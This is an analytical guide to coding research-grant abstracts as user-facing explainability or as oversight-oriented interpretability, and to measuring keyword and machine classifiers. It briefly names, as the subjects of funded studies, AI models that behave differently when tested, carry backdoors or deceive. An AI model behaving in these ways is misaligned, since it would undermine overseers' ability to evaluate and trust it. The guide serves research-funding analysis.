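Purpose is the better criterion for working out how much governments spend on keeping AI under control, because that question is about what the money is for. By this criterion, LawZero is counted, while Yao and the psycholinguists are not. But an abstract may not state a purpose. Two grants to Northeastern University, both connected with the computer scientist David Bau, illustrate this. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher, Sam Marks, to work on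 mechanistic interpretability in Bau's lab. The only sign of a purpose is the funder's standard sentence, which places the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The other is NSF's $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads. Its users will be able to modify a model's calculations as well as inspect them, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. An analyst who went by stated purpose would probably count the first grant and not the second, even though the two may well support similar experiments.

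Coding abstracts by purpose alone would also include projects that aren't interpretability research. The same round of British awards that funded LawZero also funded a Stanford team working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the team wants to make training more predictable so that developers can eventually steer models towards safer outcomes. That is a safety purpose, but the project doesn't set out to explain anything a model does.

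The best compromise is to select the projects that try to find out how a model reaches its outputs, then divide those by purpose. Coders can record the type of model in a separate column for analysts who want to count only work on frontier systems.

### The objection that there is no line

Some people would reject all three criteria, because an explanation designed for users can also serve oversight. For example, a radiologist using a model might see from an explanation that it bases its diagnoses on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan, and so catch a fault that the developers missed.

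Official documents give this objection some support. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop, treats models that are opaque to their users and models without safety guarantees as parts of one scientific challenge. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a £10 million call with a deadline of 20 October 2026, goes further by including mechanistic interpretability, counterfactuals and explanations for users with different levels of expertise among its examples of "explainable AI". If the funder treats this work as one field, an analyst needs a good reason to divide it.

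The objection shows that some projects have both purposes, which a "both" label can record, but it doesn't show that most do. A blurred boundary is a serious problem only if many awards lie close to it, and a team that studies loan applicants has a clearly different purpose from one that searches for hidden objectives.

The label "both" should require a separate phrase in the abstract for each purpose. Almost any explanation could conceivably help an overseer, so a reader who went by possible uses would mark nearly everything "both". A project on explanations for radiologists gets "both" only if the applicants also write that they will look inside the model for faults.

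### Which sentences to believe

An abstract usually mixes three kinds of text, which a coder should weight differently. Technical sentences describe what the team will build, measure or test. Public-benefit sentences describe the problem and the good that might come of solving it. Standard funder text appears in every award from the same agency or programme.

In NSF abstracts the technical sentences often come last, so a reader in a hurry would do better to start in the middle. The abstract for the *CAREER* award to Tulane University begins with black boxes, user confidence, doctors, public trust and economic growth. The sentence "This project develops a novel framework" appears about halfway through, and the investigator then describes his methods. The abstract for an award to a team in Irvine, as copied on OpenGrants, follows the same order, opening with public trust, transportation safety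 and national priorities before describing neural networks whose connections researchers can inspect directly.

Public-benefit sentences often describe a possibility instead of a plan. In one NSF education award, the researcher will build a system that generates word problems of varying difficulty. The abstract then mentions "the potential for major improvements in language model interpretability". Those improvements may happen, but they are a hoped-for side effect of research on how students learn. Applicants and their universities also tend to list desirable qualities. Lily Weng, talking to UC San Diego about one of her NSF projects, hoped for AI systems that are "transparent, controllable and aligned with human values". The phrase doesn't identify who would control the systems.

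Benefit sentences are still worth reading, because the technical part of an abstract may not mention who will use the result. A benefit sentence is good evidence if it names a user and a use, as in "doctors will be able to check a diagnosis", but not if it is as general as "society will benefit from safer AI". The Federation of American Scientists applied a similar filter when it sorted NSF grants by their stated goals. Many abstracts described efforts to include under-represented groups in the research, but the analysts didn't count these as work on fairness because they were interested in how the models behaved.

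Standard funder text should be crossed out before anyone reads the abstracts. This includes NSF's closing sentence about its statutory mission, programme prefixes such as "SLES", and sentences like Open Philanthropy's about its focus area. The programme name can go in a separate column.

Coders may need to be more lenient with British summaries. UKRI asks applicants to the explainable AI call for a public summary of up to 550 words covering the context, the challenge, the aims, and the potential applications and benefits. It doesn't ask for the method, which goes in a separate three-page document. The summaries may therefore make a project's purpose clear but give little sign of what the team will do.

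### The rule

The rule below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tried it with several independent readers. Its four labels are "explainability", "oversight-oriented interpretability", "both", and "cannot tell". If an abstract is about something else, the reader sets it aside without a label and notes why.

1. Does the team try to find out, or make visible, how an AI model reaches its outputs? If not, set the abstract aside as off-topic.
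2. Does the team look inside the model so that developers, auditors or overseers can find or correct behaviour that ordinary testing might miss? Deception, hidden objectives, backdoors and deliberate underperformance all qualify, but ordinary inaccuracy does not. If the answer is yes, copy out the phrase that decides it.
3. Will users, affected people or regulators receive an explanation of the model's outputs? If the answer is yes, copy out the phrase.
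4. Did the technical sentences settle questions 2 and 3? If not, look in the public-benefit sentences, but accept only a named user with a specific use. Write "benefit" beside any phrase that comes from there.
5. Which label follows? A yes to question 2 alone means oversight-oriented interpretability, a yes to question 3 alone means explainability, and a yes to each means both. If neither gets a yes, check whether the applicants state some other purpose. If they do, set the abstract aside as "other purpose". If they state none, or only a vague one, the label is "cannot tell", and the reader writes down the missing fact.

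Two details of question 2 are debatable. "Inside" includes the intermediate steps a system produces on the way to an answer, such as the messages between LawZero's two components. This is wider than weights and activations, and an analyst who prefers the narrow meaning can use the deciding phrases to find and remove the affected awards. Asking a model questions and reading only its final answers doesn't count under either meaning.

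The rule also excludes ordinary inaccuracy, because nearly every team that works on explanations hopes somebody will use them to find errors. Without this exclusion, a large share of explainability research would be coded as oversight, and the distinction would stop being useful.

The deciding phrase takes a few seconds to copy and is probably the most valuable part of the record. It lets a second person check a label without rereading the abstract. An analyst can also use it to recalculate the total without the labels that depend on benefit sentences, since applicants' incentives are most likely to affect those labels.

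### Eight awards

The awards in this section come from a search for instructive cases, so the proportions of the labels are meaningless. Several labels are based on announcements, so anyone making a real count would need to check them against the abstracts.

The clearest case of oversight is an award from the Alignment Project to three research leaders in Tübingen. ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that they will study models that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. They plan to release probing methods, code for steering models, and benchmarks. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The announcement doesn't give the amount, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the fund's 2025 grants at between £50,000 and £1 million.

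The NSF grant to Weng and Berk Ustun, on people refused loans or jobs, is at the other end. The word "safety" in the university's headline doesn't affect the label, because the work concerns what these applicants can do about a decision.

The Tulane award is harder to code. The investigator wants models to recognise typical patterns in data and reason from them, so that a person can see how and why a model reached a decision. He expects this to help doctors and engineers and to "enhance safety in high-stakes applications". He also mentions "systematic identification of errors", but the answer to question 2 is no because nothing in the abstract suggests behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. The label is therefore explainability. It is unclear where the project belongs by the method criterion, because the team redesigns a model's internals instead of examining those of an existing model.

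NSF's *CICI* award to Kansas State University (2026, judging by its number) mixes the two vocabularies more than any of the others. The project is about language models that help nuclear reactor operators interpret procedures, sensor logs and alarms. Its title contains "XAI", and the team promises an "explainable artificial intelligence framework". But the applicants are worried about poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. They will trace outputs back to inputs and internal representations, use the results to find the bad data, and make the model unlearn it. The operators receive recommendations that the system has screened, but the abstract doesn't mention giving them explanations. The label is therefore oversight-oriented interpretability.

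In the table, "yes" means that the award would count as oversight by that criterion alone.

| Award | Deciding phrase | Method | System | Purpose | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness, ELLIS Institute; Alignment Project, 2026; amount not announced | "AI models that behave differently during evaluation than during their deployment" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversight-oriented interpretability |
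| Refused applicants, UC San Diego; NSF, 2024; $1.2 million | People whom a model refuses no matter what they do (paraphrase) | No | No | No | Explainability |
| Interpretable patterns, Tulane; NSF, 2026; $597,729 expected, $418,410 obligated | "help professionals such as doctors and engineers make better-informed decisions" (benefit) | Unclear | No | No | Explainability |
| Reactor language models, Kansas State; NSF, 2026; $899,868 | "detect and remove poisoned or low-quality training data" | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Oversight-oriented interpretability |
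| Code generation, George Mason University; NSF, 2026; $674,100 | "how interpretability insights can be used to improve AI coding systems" | Yes | Yes | No | Set aside: other purpose |
| Sentence meaning, New York University; NSF, 2025; $763,741 | "How do people derive meaning from sentences?" | Yes | Yes | No | Set aside: off-topic |
| Scientist AI, LawZero; Alignment Project, first round; amount not announced | "easier to supervise and less prone to manipulative behaviour" | No | Yes | Yes | Oversight-oriented interpretability |
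| National Deep Inference Fabric, Northeastern University; NSF, 2024; $9 million | None. Missing: what the experiments are for | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Cannot tell |

None of the eight awards is coded "both". The reactor project would have qualified if the team had also promised to show operators why the system blocked a prompt. The UKRI call, whose projects start in February 2027, may well produce some "both" cases, since it invites both kinds of work under one heading.

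The result for the National Deep Inference Fabric is uncomfortable, because that award is more than twice as large as the table's four other single-university NSF awards of 2025 and 2026 put together. Still, "cannot tell" is the right label for it. Bau told Northeastern University (2024) that the aim was to help humanity use these systems effectively, and he named safety issues as one subject among several, as the abstract does. The platform's users will decide how much of their work concerns oversight. (The Federation of American Scientists put general research resources such as university computing clusters under "capabilities", which would be another defensible choice here.)

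Readers will also need the label "cannot tell" whenever they have little more than a title. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports an $800,000 NSF award to the University of Illinois for "Monitoring, Improving, and Certifying Safe Foundation Models". That title doesn't show whether the team might monitor activations or only outputs. "CLIO: Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight", a project in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, has "oversight" in its name, but that could easily mean a hospital's supervision of a product. In both cases, readers should look for the abstract before settling for "cannot tell".

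A single word in a technical sentence can also mislead. NSF's record of an award on how features emerge in neural networks mentions "improving or controlling current architectures". "Controlling" sounds like oversight, but the aims around it are mathematical principles and new architectures. If the rest of the abstract doesn't explain what the team wants to control and why, the word shouldn't decide the label.

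### Two readers and their disagreements

Two people should label each abstract without seeing each other's answers. If there are too many abstracts for that, they can both label a random sample and divide the rest. Ideally, a third person first removes the funder's standard text, the amount and the investigators' names. A reader who knows that a lab specialises in AI safety will tend to find safety in its abstracts. A trial on about thirty abstracts, with a discussion afterwards, should expose the worst misunderstandings before the real work starts.

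The readers should keep their original labels and calculate their agreement before discussing any of the real abstracts, because agreement calculated afterward only measures how well they negotiate. Double coding would test the Federation of American Scientists' hope that specific research categories would produce more agreement than a simple choice between "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". The Federation admitted that many of its own decisions were judgement calls.

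Most disagreements are quick to settle because each reader copies out the phrase that decided their label. One reader might label the reactor project "both" and copy out "explainable artificial intelligence framework", while the other labels it "oversight" and copies out the words about poisoned data. Question 3 requires somebody to receive an explanation, and the first reader's phrase doesn't identify anyone, so the second reader's label stands.

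If both readers copy out the same phrase and still disagree, the rule is usually unclear. "Systematic identification of errors" in the Tulane abstract would have caused such a disagreement if question 2 didn't exclude ordinary inaccuracy. When readers disagree this way, a third person should decide, and the readers should add the decision to the written rule with the abstract as an example. They then have to apply the new wording to any similar abstracts they have already labelled, because otherwise the earlier and later labels will follow different rules.

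Readers should label an abstract "both" only when it supports two purposes, explainability and oversight, because an analyst who later sees the label will assume that it does. They should use "cannot tell" only when the abstract lacks a fact they need to classify it, and they should be able to name that fact. Two readers who disagree over "explainability" and "oversight" shouldn't use either label as a compromise.

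Rare labels make the agreement figures unstable. If two readers each mark 5 of 100 abstracts as oversight and have 4 of those in common, they agree on 98 abstracts. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so Cohen's kappa is 0.79. With one fewer abstract in common, raw agreement slips to 96%, but kappa drops from a respectable 0.79 to a mediocre 0.58. The readers can reduce this problem by double coding a larger sample or by adding extra abstracts that look likely to concern oversight. If they add extra abstracts, they should report that agreement figure separately, since it no longer describes a random sample of the awards.

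## Keyword classifiers and their errors

Two people can carefully read a few hundred abstracts, but a funder's database holds tens of thousands. Many analysts therefore start with a keyword classifier, a rule that labels an abstract by the listed words it contains. It takes almost no resources to run, and anyone who applies the same list to the same abstracts will get the same labels. But it only checks which words occur, and the difference between an explainability grant and an oversight grant often depends on the meaning of a whole sentence.

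### The parts of a query

The classifier relies on a list of terms. Most search tools also allow wildcards, where an asterisk stands for any ending, so "decept*" matches both "deception" and "deceptive". Wildcards can match too little or too much. "Explain*" misses "explanation", which drops the "i". "SHAP*", meant for the attribution method, matches every abstract that mentions a shape. LIME, the other popular attribution method, shares its name with a soil treatment, so searching for it can also match abstracts about soil.

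An analyst can also require neighbouring words, such as counting "alignment" only when it appears within three words of "model", which removes most genetics abstracts. An exclusion drops any abstract that contains a particular phrase, whatever else it contains. For example, a query that pairs "black box" with "clinician" would return pharmacology abstracts unless it excluded "black box warning", an American label for drugs with serious risks. Exclusions can also remove relevant abstracts. If the analyst excludes "deepfake" to filter out work on fabricated video, the query also drops a project on deceptive language models if its abstract mentions deepfakes in the opening sentence.

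With two lists, one for each kind of research, the analyst can calculate a score from the balance of matches:

$$s = \frac{n_o}{n_o + n_e}$$

Here *n*ₒ is the number of matches from the oversight list and *n*ₑ the number from the explainability list. A score of 1 means only oversight terms matched, and 0 means only explainability terms did. One match out of one gives the same score as ten out of ten, so it helps to record the number of matches beside the score.

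### Two queries tried on the coded awards

This is a short query for oversight-oriented interpretability. An abstract has to match both of the first two lines and avoid the third.

```
(interpret* OR "internal representation*" OR probing OR activations)
AND (decept* OR backdoor* OR "hidden objective*" OR alignment NEAR/3 model*)
NOT (phishing OR deepfake* OR "sequence alignment")
```

The query for explainability has the same structure, with a method or complaint in the first line and a person in the second.

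```
(explain* OR explanation* OR recourse OR "black box*")
AND (user* OR applicant* OR doctor* OR clinician* OR operator*)
NOT ("black box warning*")
```

The table shows the results of both queries on the eight awards already coded by hand. These results come from titles and short extracts. Searching the full abstracts could turn a miss into a match or produce a new false match.

| Award, with its label by hand | Oversight query | Explainability query |
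|---|---|---|
| Test awareness (oversight) | **Miss.** "Probing" matches the first line, but nothing matches the second | Left out, correctly |
| Reactor language models (oversight) | Match, correctly: "internal representations", "backdoors" | **False match:** "explainable", "operators" |
| Scientist AI (oversight) | **Miss.** "Deception" matches the second line, but nothing matches the first | Left out, correctly |
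| Refused applicants (explainability) | Left out, correctly | **Miss**, unless the abstract uses "recourse" or "explanation" |
| Interpretable patterns (explainability) | Left out, correctly | Match, correctly: "black boxes", "doctors" |
| Code generation (other purpose) | Left out, correctly, despite "interpretability" | Left out, correctly |
| Sentence meaning (off-topic) | **False match:** "Interpretations", "Human-Model Alignment" | Left out, correctly |
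| National Deep Inference Fabric (cannot tell) | Left out | Left out |

The oversight query returns one of the three oversight awards and a project on how people read sentences. These awards are too few and too deliberately chosen to give meaningful rates, but the individual failures are instructive.

The team in Tübingen describes the behaviour it is worried about ("AI models that behave differently during evaluation") without using any of the usual names for it. LawZero is explicit about its concern with deception, but it doesn't mention probes or activations because it is designing a system that people can follow from the start. The reactor project uses explainability terms, and a query can't establish that the operators won't receive the explanations. Its four matches split evenly, giving a score of 0.5, which suggests a project with two purposes, although a human reader found only one.

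The psycholinguistics award is the most annoying of the false matches, because the neighbouring-word rule was supposed to prevent it. Its title has "Alignment" next to "Model", but the researchers use "alignment" in a different sense.

Of these results, an analyst is least likely to notice the one for the National Deep Inference Fabric. The query has no "cannot tell" category, so it excludes the award just as it would an unrelated grant, and the count omits $9 million without any indication.

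Adding "behave differently" to the second line would fix the Tübingen miss, but the query would then also match an abstract about "probing" the surfaces of alloys that behave differently under load. A few more repairs would get all eight awards right, but this would be little evidence of how well the query works on other abstracts, since the analyst would have written it to fit these eight. A fair test needs abstracts that weren't used to choose the terms.

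### Which list holds "explainability"

Roytburg and Miller's study, which separated papers on AI safety from papers on AI ethics, is the fullest published example of the two-list method. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand from surveys of each field. Two graduate researchers, one from each field, reviewed the lists. For each paper with at least one match, Roytburg and Miller used a language model to check from the title and abstract whether the main topic was in fact safety or ethics. They then scored the remaining papers by the share of keyword matches that came from the safety list. They called papers that scored 1 "pure" safety, papers that scored 0 "pure" ethics, and the rest "mixed".

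The model was also asked to name each paper's field, but its answer didn't affect the score. The keywords alone determined how each paper was classified, so the classification depends heavily on which list each word is in.

The appendix lists "interpretability", "explainability", "mechanistic interpretability", "AI transparency" and "black-box models" as safety keywords, and plain "transparency" as an ethics keyword. A paper on explainability for loan applicants that matched no other term would therefore count as pure safety, with the same score as a paper on detecting deceptive models. This contradicts Roytburg and Miller's own account, which places explanations for affected people in ethics. If the software matches parts of phrases, as simple searches do, "AI transparency" would also match "transparency" and count once for each list. Adding "AI" before "transparency" could then move a paper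 from pure ethics to mixed.

None of this is a serious flaw in a study of who collaborates with whom across safety and ethics. But an analyst who used the same lists to separate explainability from oversight would misclassify a large share of the abstracts in question. For that purpose, "explainability" belongs on the other list, and "interpretability" is better counted only when a second marker appears with it.

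Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated to either. The lists found 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. These recall figures are probably too high, because the labelled safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

The false-positive rate, the share of papers outside a category that were wrongly labelled as belonging to it, was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. It isn't clear whether the safety test counted only the 75 unrelated papers as outside the category or the 75 ethics papers as well, and the percentages fit either reading. Precision for safety would be about 69% in the first case and 52% in the second. It would be lower in a real database, where safety papers are much rarer than one in three.

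High false-positive rates were the reason for adding the language model. How much it removed depended heavily on the conference:

| Conference | All papers | After keywords | After the language model | Share removed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES (AI ethics) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 4% |
| AAAI (AI in general) | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 24% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 47% |
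| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 65% |

At an ethics conference such as AIES, nearly every paper is on topic, so the choice of keywords hardly matters. Among language-processing papers, the model rejected about two of every three that the same list had selected. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "hate speech" and "misinformation", which many language researchers study how to detect with software. A grant database covers even more subjects than the ACL Anthology, so a list that works well at AIES may do badly there.

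To check the model, two people labelled 120 of its decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of .925 between the two people, and agreement with the model of .91 for one and .94 for the other. The kappa is probably mislabelled raw agreement, because they give the number of examples behind it as 111, and 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925. The other two figures come from 109 and 113 examples in the same way. If each person had accepted about half of the papers, roughly the share that the model kept overall, the true kappa would be about 0.85. That is still good agreement, but deciding whether a paper belongs to safety or ethics at all is easier than deciding why somebody wanted to interpret a model, which is the question a grant analyst faces.

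### One list for everything

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, didn't try to separate explainability from oversight-oriented interpretability. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and counted a paper as work on "safety and reliability" if it matched any of 23 terms. The list includes "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" alongside "oversight" and "control", as well as words as general as "evaluation", "risk" and "trust". The last term, "value alignment", is redundant because "alignment" is also on the list.

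This first stage roughly halved the collection. Strauss and colleagues then asked a small OpenAI model whether it agreed that each remaining paper concerned safety and reliability, which removed about two thirds of them and left 1,178. Going by the model's answers, at most about a third of the papers selected by keyword were relevant. This isn't a measured precision, since the model also makes mistakes, but a low figure is unsurprising because nearly every paper on machine learning contains an evaluation.

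The model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories. "Interpretability and Transparency" covers explaining a model's behaviour, clarifying its decisions and increasing trust, while deception by models falls under alignment. A paper that trains probes to catch a deceptive model fits both categories but can have only one label. Oversight-oriented interpretability is therefore likely to be split between them, with some of it counted together with explainability. The published totals cannot be used to separate explainability from oversight-oriented work.

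Strauss and colleagues built the collection with a search that identified generative AI partly by the word "transformer". That's a sensible choice for papers from AI companies, but an NSF search for the word would also return many electrical engineering grants.

### Why finding AI research is easier

Keywords work better when the task is only to find AI research, because the techniques have distinctive names. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, used keywords to identify AI publications in a database of 74.6 million publications. They then used two- and three-word phrases from those publications, such as "convolutional neural network", to estimate how much each discipline was using AI. That phrase almost always refers to the technique, so it is good evidence whatever the purpose of the research. "Interpretable" is less useful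 for telling explainability from oversight-oriented interpretability, because that distinction depends on the purpose of the research, and researchers have no standard vocabulary for describing purpose.

Even a list of distinctive names goes out of date quickly. Gao and Wang repeated their analysis for 2015 to 2019 with a list of AI phrases frozen at 2015, and the results differed substantially from those with a current list. They took this as a sign that scientists benefit from the newest AI methods.

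### The keyword search of NSF awards

In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Senator Ted Cruz, published the largest documented attempt to classify NSF awards by keyword. Their report covered awards that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas, and they released the list of awards in February 2025. Their method is relevant here because they searched the same kind of text that an analyst of AI funding would search, and used almost every device described above.

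They had 699 keywords and phrases, with over 800,000 variations in spelling and format. The committee's appendix gives the number of awards left after each step:

| Step | Awards left |
|---|---|
| All NSF awards made between 20 January 2021 and 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| At least one keyword or phrase | 29,099 |
| More than one | 25,981 |
| Words that form a required phrase, such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
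| More than one keyword or phrase still matching | 6,580 |
| Search for words with several meanings, such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Individual reading of 1,461 awards | 3,483 |

The word list alone matched 90% of everything NSF funded. Later steps did nearly all the narrowing, and requiring certain phrases removed the most matches.

Many false matches survived all of this. In 2025 the House Science Committee Democrats, Cruz's political opponents, published a rebuttal with examples that anyone can check against the abstracts. One award concerned "female-biased dimorphism" in leopard seals, and another the energy "barriers" in a molecular switch. An AI project matched on "biased" because its abstract says that neural networks are biased towards texture over shape in images. ProPublica found an award for a medical sensor whose abstract repeatedly used "POC" to mean "point of care",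 which Cruz's committee had listed as an abbreviation for people of colour.

ProPublica also describes an award on the evolution of mint plants that apparently matched on "diversify", which referred to the plants, and "female", which referred to a young scientist on the team. Requiring two matches is meant to prevent such errors, but it fails when a list has many ambiguous words, because two accidental matches in one abstract are then quite likely. A list for oversight research that included "circuit" and "probe" would have the same weakness, since it would match an abstract about an integrated circuit for an ultrasound probe.

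Words with two meanings were probably a minor source of error. The only estimate of the list's precision comes from a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*. Its author read 100 awards chosen at random from the published list and judged that 40 fitted the committee's description, 20 were borderline and 40 didn't fit. He attributed about 90% of the false matches to one kind of sentence, usually near the end of the abstract, in which applicants promised that their work on subjects such as batteryless devices or ovarian cancer would also help women or minorities in science. The estimate relies on one person's judgment and has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. Still, he shares some of Cruz's objections to this kind of funding, and the House Democrats, who share none of them, also concluded that most of the awards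 were listed because of their outreach plans rather than their core research.

The committee's staff reached a very different figure, removing only 31 (2%) of the 1,461 awards they read individually. Those awards weren't a random sample, since they included every one above $1 million. But the larger reason for the difference is presumably that the staff thought a sentence about outreach was enough to put an award on the list, and the blogger didn't. Better keywords can't resolve this disagreement about the coding rule, and a classifier's precision can't be measured until the rule is settled.

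Similarly, a keyword classifier for interpretability gives a closing promise of "transparent and trustworthy" AI, or a funder's standard text, the same weight as the description of the experiments. ProPublica traced the match for one flood-control project to NSF's description of the funding programme, which appeared in more than two dozen other awards on the list. Deleting standard sentences before running the query helps, as it does with human readers. Searching the technical sentences separately, where they can be identified, also helps.

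Duplicates are another problem. The House Democrats found that 14% of the award descriptions on the list were copies of one another. When several universities share a project, NSF often gives each its own award, and the abstracts may be identical. Each award is separate funding, so the analyst should keep them all when counting spending. But a keyword that wrongly matches one abstract also wrongly matches its copies, and a test sample with three copies of the same abstract has fewer independent cases than it appears to.

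Mistakes in a keyword list like this can affect researchers' grants. According to Higher Ed Dive, NSF told a court that it had based its own keyword list on the Cruz report, and the government said in the same case that it had relied heavily on broad keyword searches when it cut researchers' grants. House Democrats report that NSF staff had to review about 10,000 awards that contained listed words.

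### Looking for the misses

Everyone who checked the Senate committee's list read only awards that were on it, and Roytburg and Miller's two readers saw only papers that had already matched a keyword. False matches are easy to find this way because they are all among the documents being read. To find relevant documents the query missed, an analyst has to search among those it left out.

The usual way to estimate recall is to read a random sample of the unmatched abstracts. In an invented example, a query finds 40 genuine oversight awards and leaves 5,000 other AI abstracts unmatched. The analyst reads 250 of the 5,000 and finds 3 oversight awards. That rate of 1.2% suggests about 60 misses in all and a recall of 40%. But because the estimate rests on only 3 awards, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 170, so recall could be anywhere from 19% to 76%.

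Reading more abstracts helps, but slowly. It's more efficient to start with the near misses, which are abstracts that match only one of the query's two required lines. Both oversight awards that the query above missed were of this kind. The Tübingen project matched the line on method, and LawZero's matched the line on purpose. Near misses are far fewer than the other abstracts in the database, and a much higher share of them are probably oversight awards. The analyst can read most of them, randomly sample a smaller share of the abstracts that match neither line, and scale up each result according to the share read.

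## Trained and prompted classifiers and their errors

Trained and prompted classifiers use more of the abstract than a keyword query does. A trained classifier is a statistical model that an analyst fits to abstracts people have already labelled. A prompted classifier is a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that labels an abstract using definitions the analyst supplies. Researchers have published error rates for both kinds, but mostly for scientific papers. The most fully documented rates are for a classifier that treats explainability as part of AI safety.

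### How each kind produces a label

To build a trained classifier, an analyst needs hundreds or thousands of labelled abstracts. Software turns each one into numbers. In the simplest version there is one number per word of vocabulary, 1 if the abstract contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. A common next step is logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and converts the total into a probability:

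$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

The *x* values are the ones and zeros, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a starting value that is low when the target label is rare. The software adjusts *b* and the weights until the probabilities fit the human labels as closely as possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier for oversight has a starting value of −1.5 and these weights: "activations" +1.5, "deceptive" +2.5, "explanation" −1 and "applicants" −2. An abstract with "activations" and "deceptive" gets a total of 2.5, which is a probability of 92%. An abstract with only "activations" gets 50%, and one with "activations", "explanation" and "applicants" gets 5%. The analyst picks the probability threshold for labeling an abstract as oversight. A lower threshold raises recall but lowers precision.

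This improves on a keyword list because nobody has to guess how much each word should count. But the simple version still treats words separately, so it would also give 92% to a study of brain activations in deceptive witnesses.

Newer trained classifiers replace the ones and zeros with an embedding, a list of numbers from a network that others have already trained on a large amount of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used one such network, SPECTER, to find papers on cybersecurity (*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, 2024). Getting training labels took them little work, because researchers who post preprints on arXiv tag them by subject and the site's editors correct the tags.

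NSF's records have no tag for oversight, so an analyst of interpretability grants would have to label abstracts by hand. If 3% of the abstracts concern oversight, finding 200 examples by random sampling would require reading about 6,700 abstracts. A keyword query can find training examples much faster, but the abstracts used to measure the classifier's errors should still come from a random sample.

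A prompted classifier needs no fitting. The analyst writes a prompt containing the definitions, some rules for borderline cases and the required answer format. A program inserts each title and abstract into the prompt, sends it to a language model and reads the label from the answer. If the prompt contains no labelled examples, researchers call the method "zero-shot". The definitions then replace the labelled examples, and where a definition is vague, the language model relies on associations it learned in training. Its answers may also vary between runs, depending on the settings.

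Human coders still have to settle the coding rule before anyone writes the prompt, label a small set of abstracts to try out the wording, and label a separate random sample to measure the errors. Aiken and colleagues did this for two of their subjects and reported that they labelled far fewer papers than a trained classifier would have needed.

### The Observatory's AI safety classifier

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks AI safety research with a trained classifier. ETO's *How we define "AI safety research" in our tools* (2023) defines the subject as research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use. It lists topics that ordinarily count, including robustness, undesired bias, alignment with human values, the monitoring and control of AI systems and, without qualification, "AI explainability".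 The definition is deliberately broad, and ETO warns that readers with a narrower idea of safety may find that its figures cover a different body of work.

Like the coding rule above, ETO's instructions to its readers require an article's main subject to qualify, so a short impact assessment at the end isn't enough. Other instructions differ from the rule. For example, readers must mark an article as not safety if its subject is unclear, whereas the rule would use "cannot tell".

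ETO's *Documentation* describes how the staff turned this definition into a classifier. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed on 75%.

ETO then used weak supervision to get more use from a small number of human labels. It added 15,000 unlabelled articles on AI and divided the whole collection into 15% for development, 15% for validation and 70% for training. Using the development articles, the team built 83 labelling functions, small rules that each vote on an article or abstain. For example, a function might vote for safety whenever a title contains "adversarial examples". Sixty-nine of the functions matched keywords, text patterns or dates, and the other 14 checked which cluster of similar articles an article belonged to. The team selected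 functions with a precision of at least 74% on the development articles.

Together the functions covered 99% of the development articles, with about five votes per article, and conflicted on 10.5%. Software combined the votes into a provisional label for each article, and ETO fitted a logistic regression to those labels. On the validation articles, precision was 73.1%, recall 79.8% and F1 76.3%.

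ETO also gives an average F1 of 82.5% for the two labels, "safety" and "not safety", which allows a rough estimate of the validation set's makeup. About 309 of every 1,000 articles would be on safety. The classifier would find 247 of these, miss 62 and wrongly accept 91 of the other 691. If the double-coded articles had the same mix, two readers labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 57% of them, and the 75% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.42.

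By the same calculation, the classifier matched the human labels on about 85% of articles, more often than the second group of readers did. But the team that labelled the articles also built the functions, so the classifier probably reproduces that team's labelling habits, including the debatable ones. The double-coded articles may also have been harder than average. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the classifier identifies AI safety research more accurately than CSET's researchers.

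Precision would change in a different collection. ETO chose its articles partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety was much more common among them than in AI research generally. In a database where only 5% of records concern safety, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 24%. The real figure might be higher, because an off-topic paper from a safety workshop is harder to reject than an ordinary paper on image recognition.

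None of these figures measures how well a classifier separates explainability from oversight. Both kinds of research are AI safety by ETO's definition, so the classifier could reach 100% precision and 100% recall without distinguishing them. The errors aren't informative either, because a false match is an article that ETO's readers placed outside safety. An analyst could use a classifier like this to narrow a large database, but would then need another method to divide the accepted abstracts.

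### Subjects and purposes

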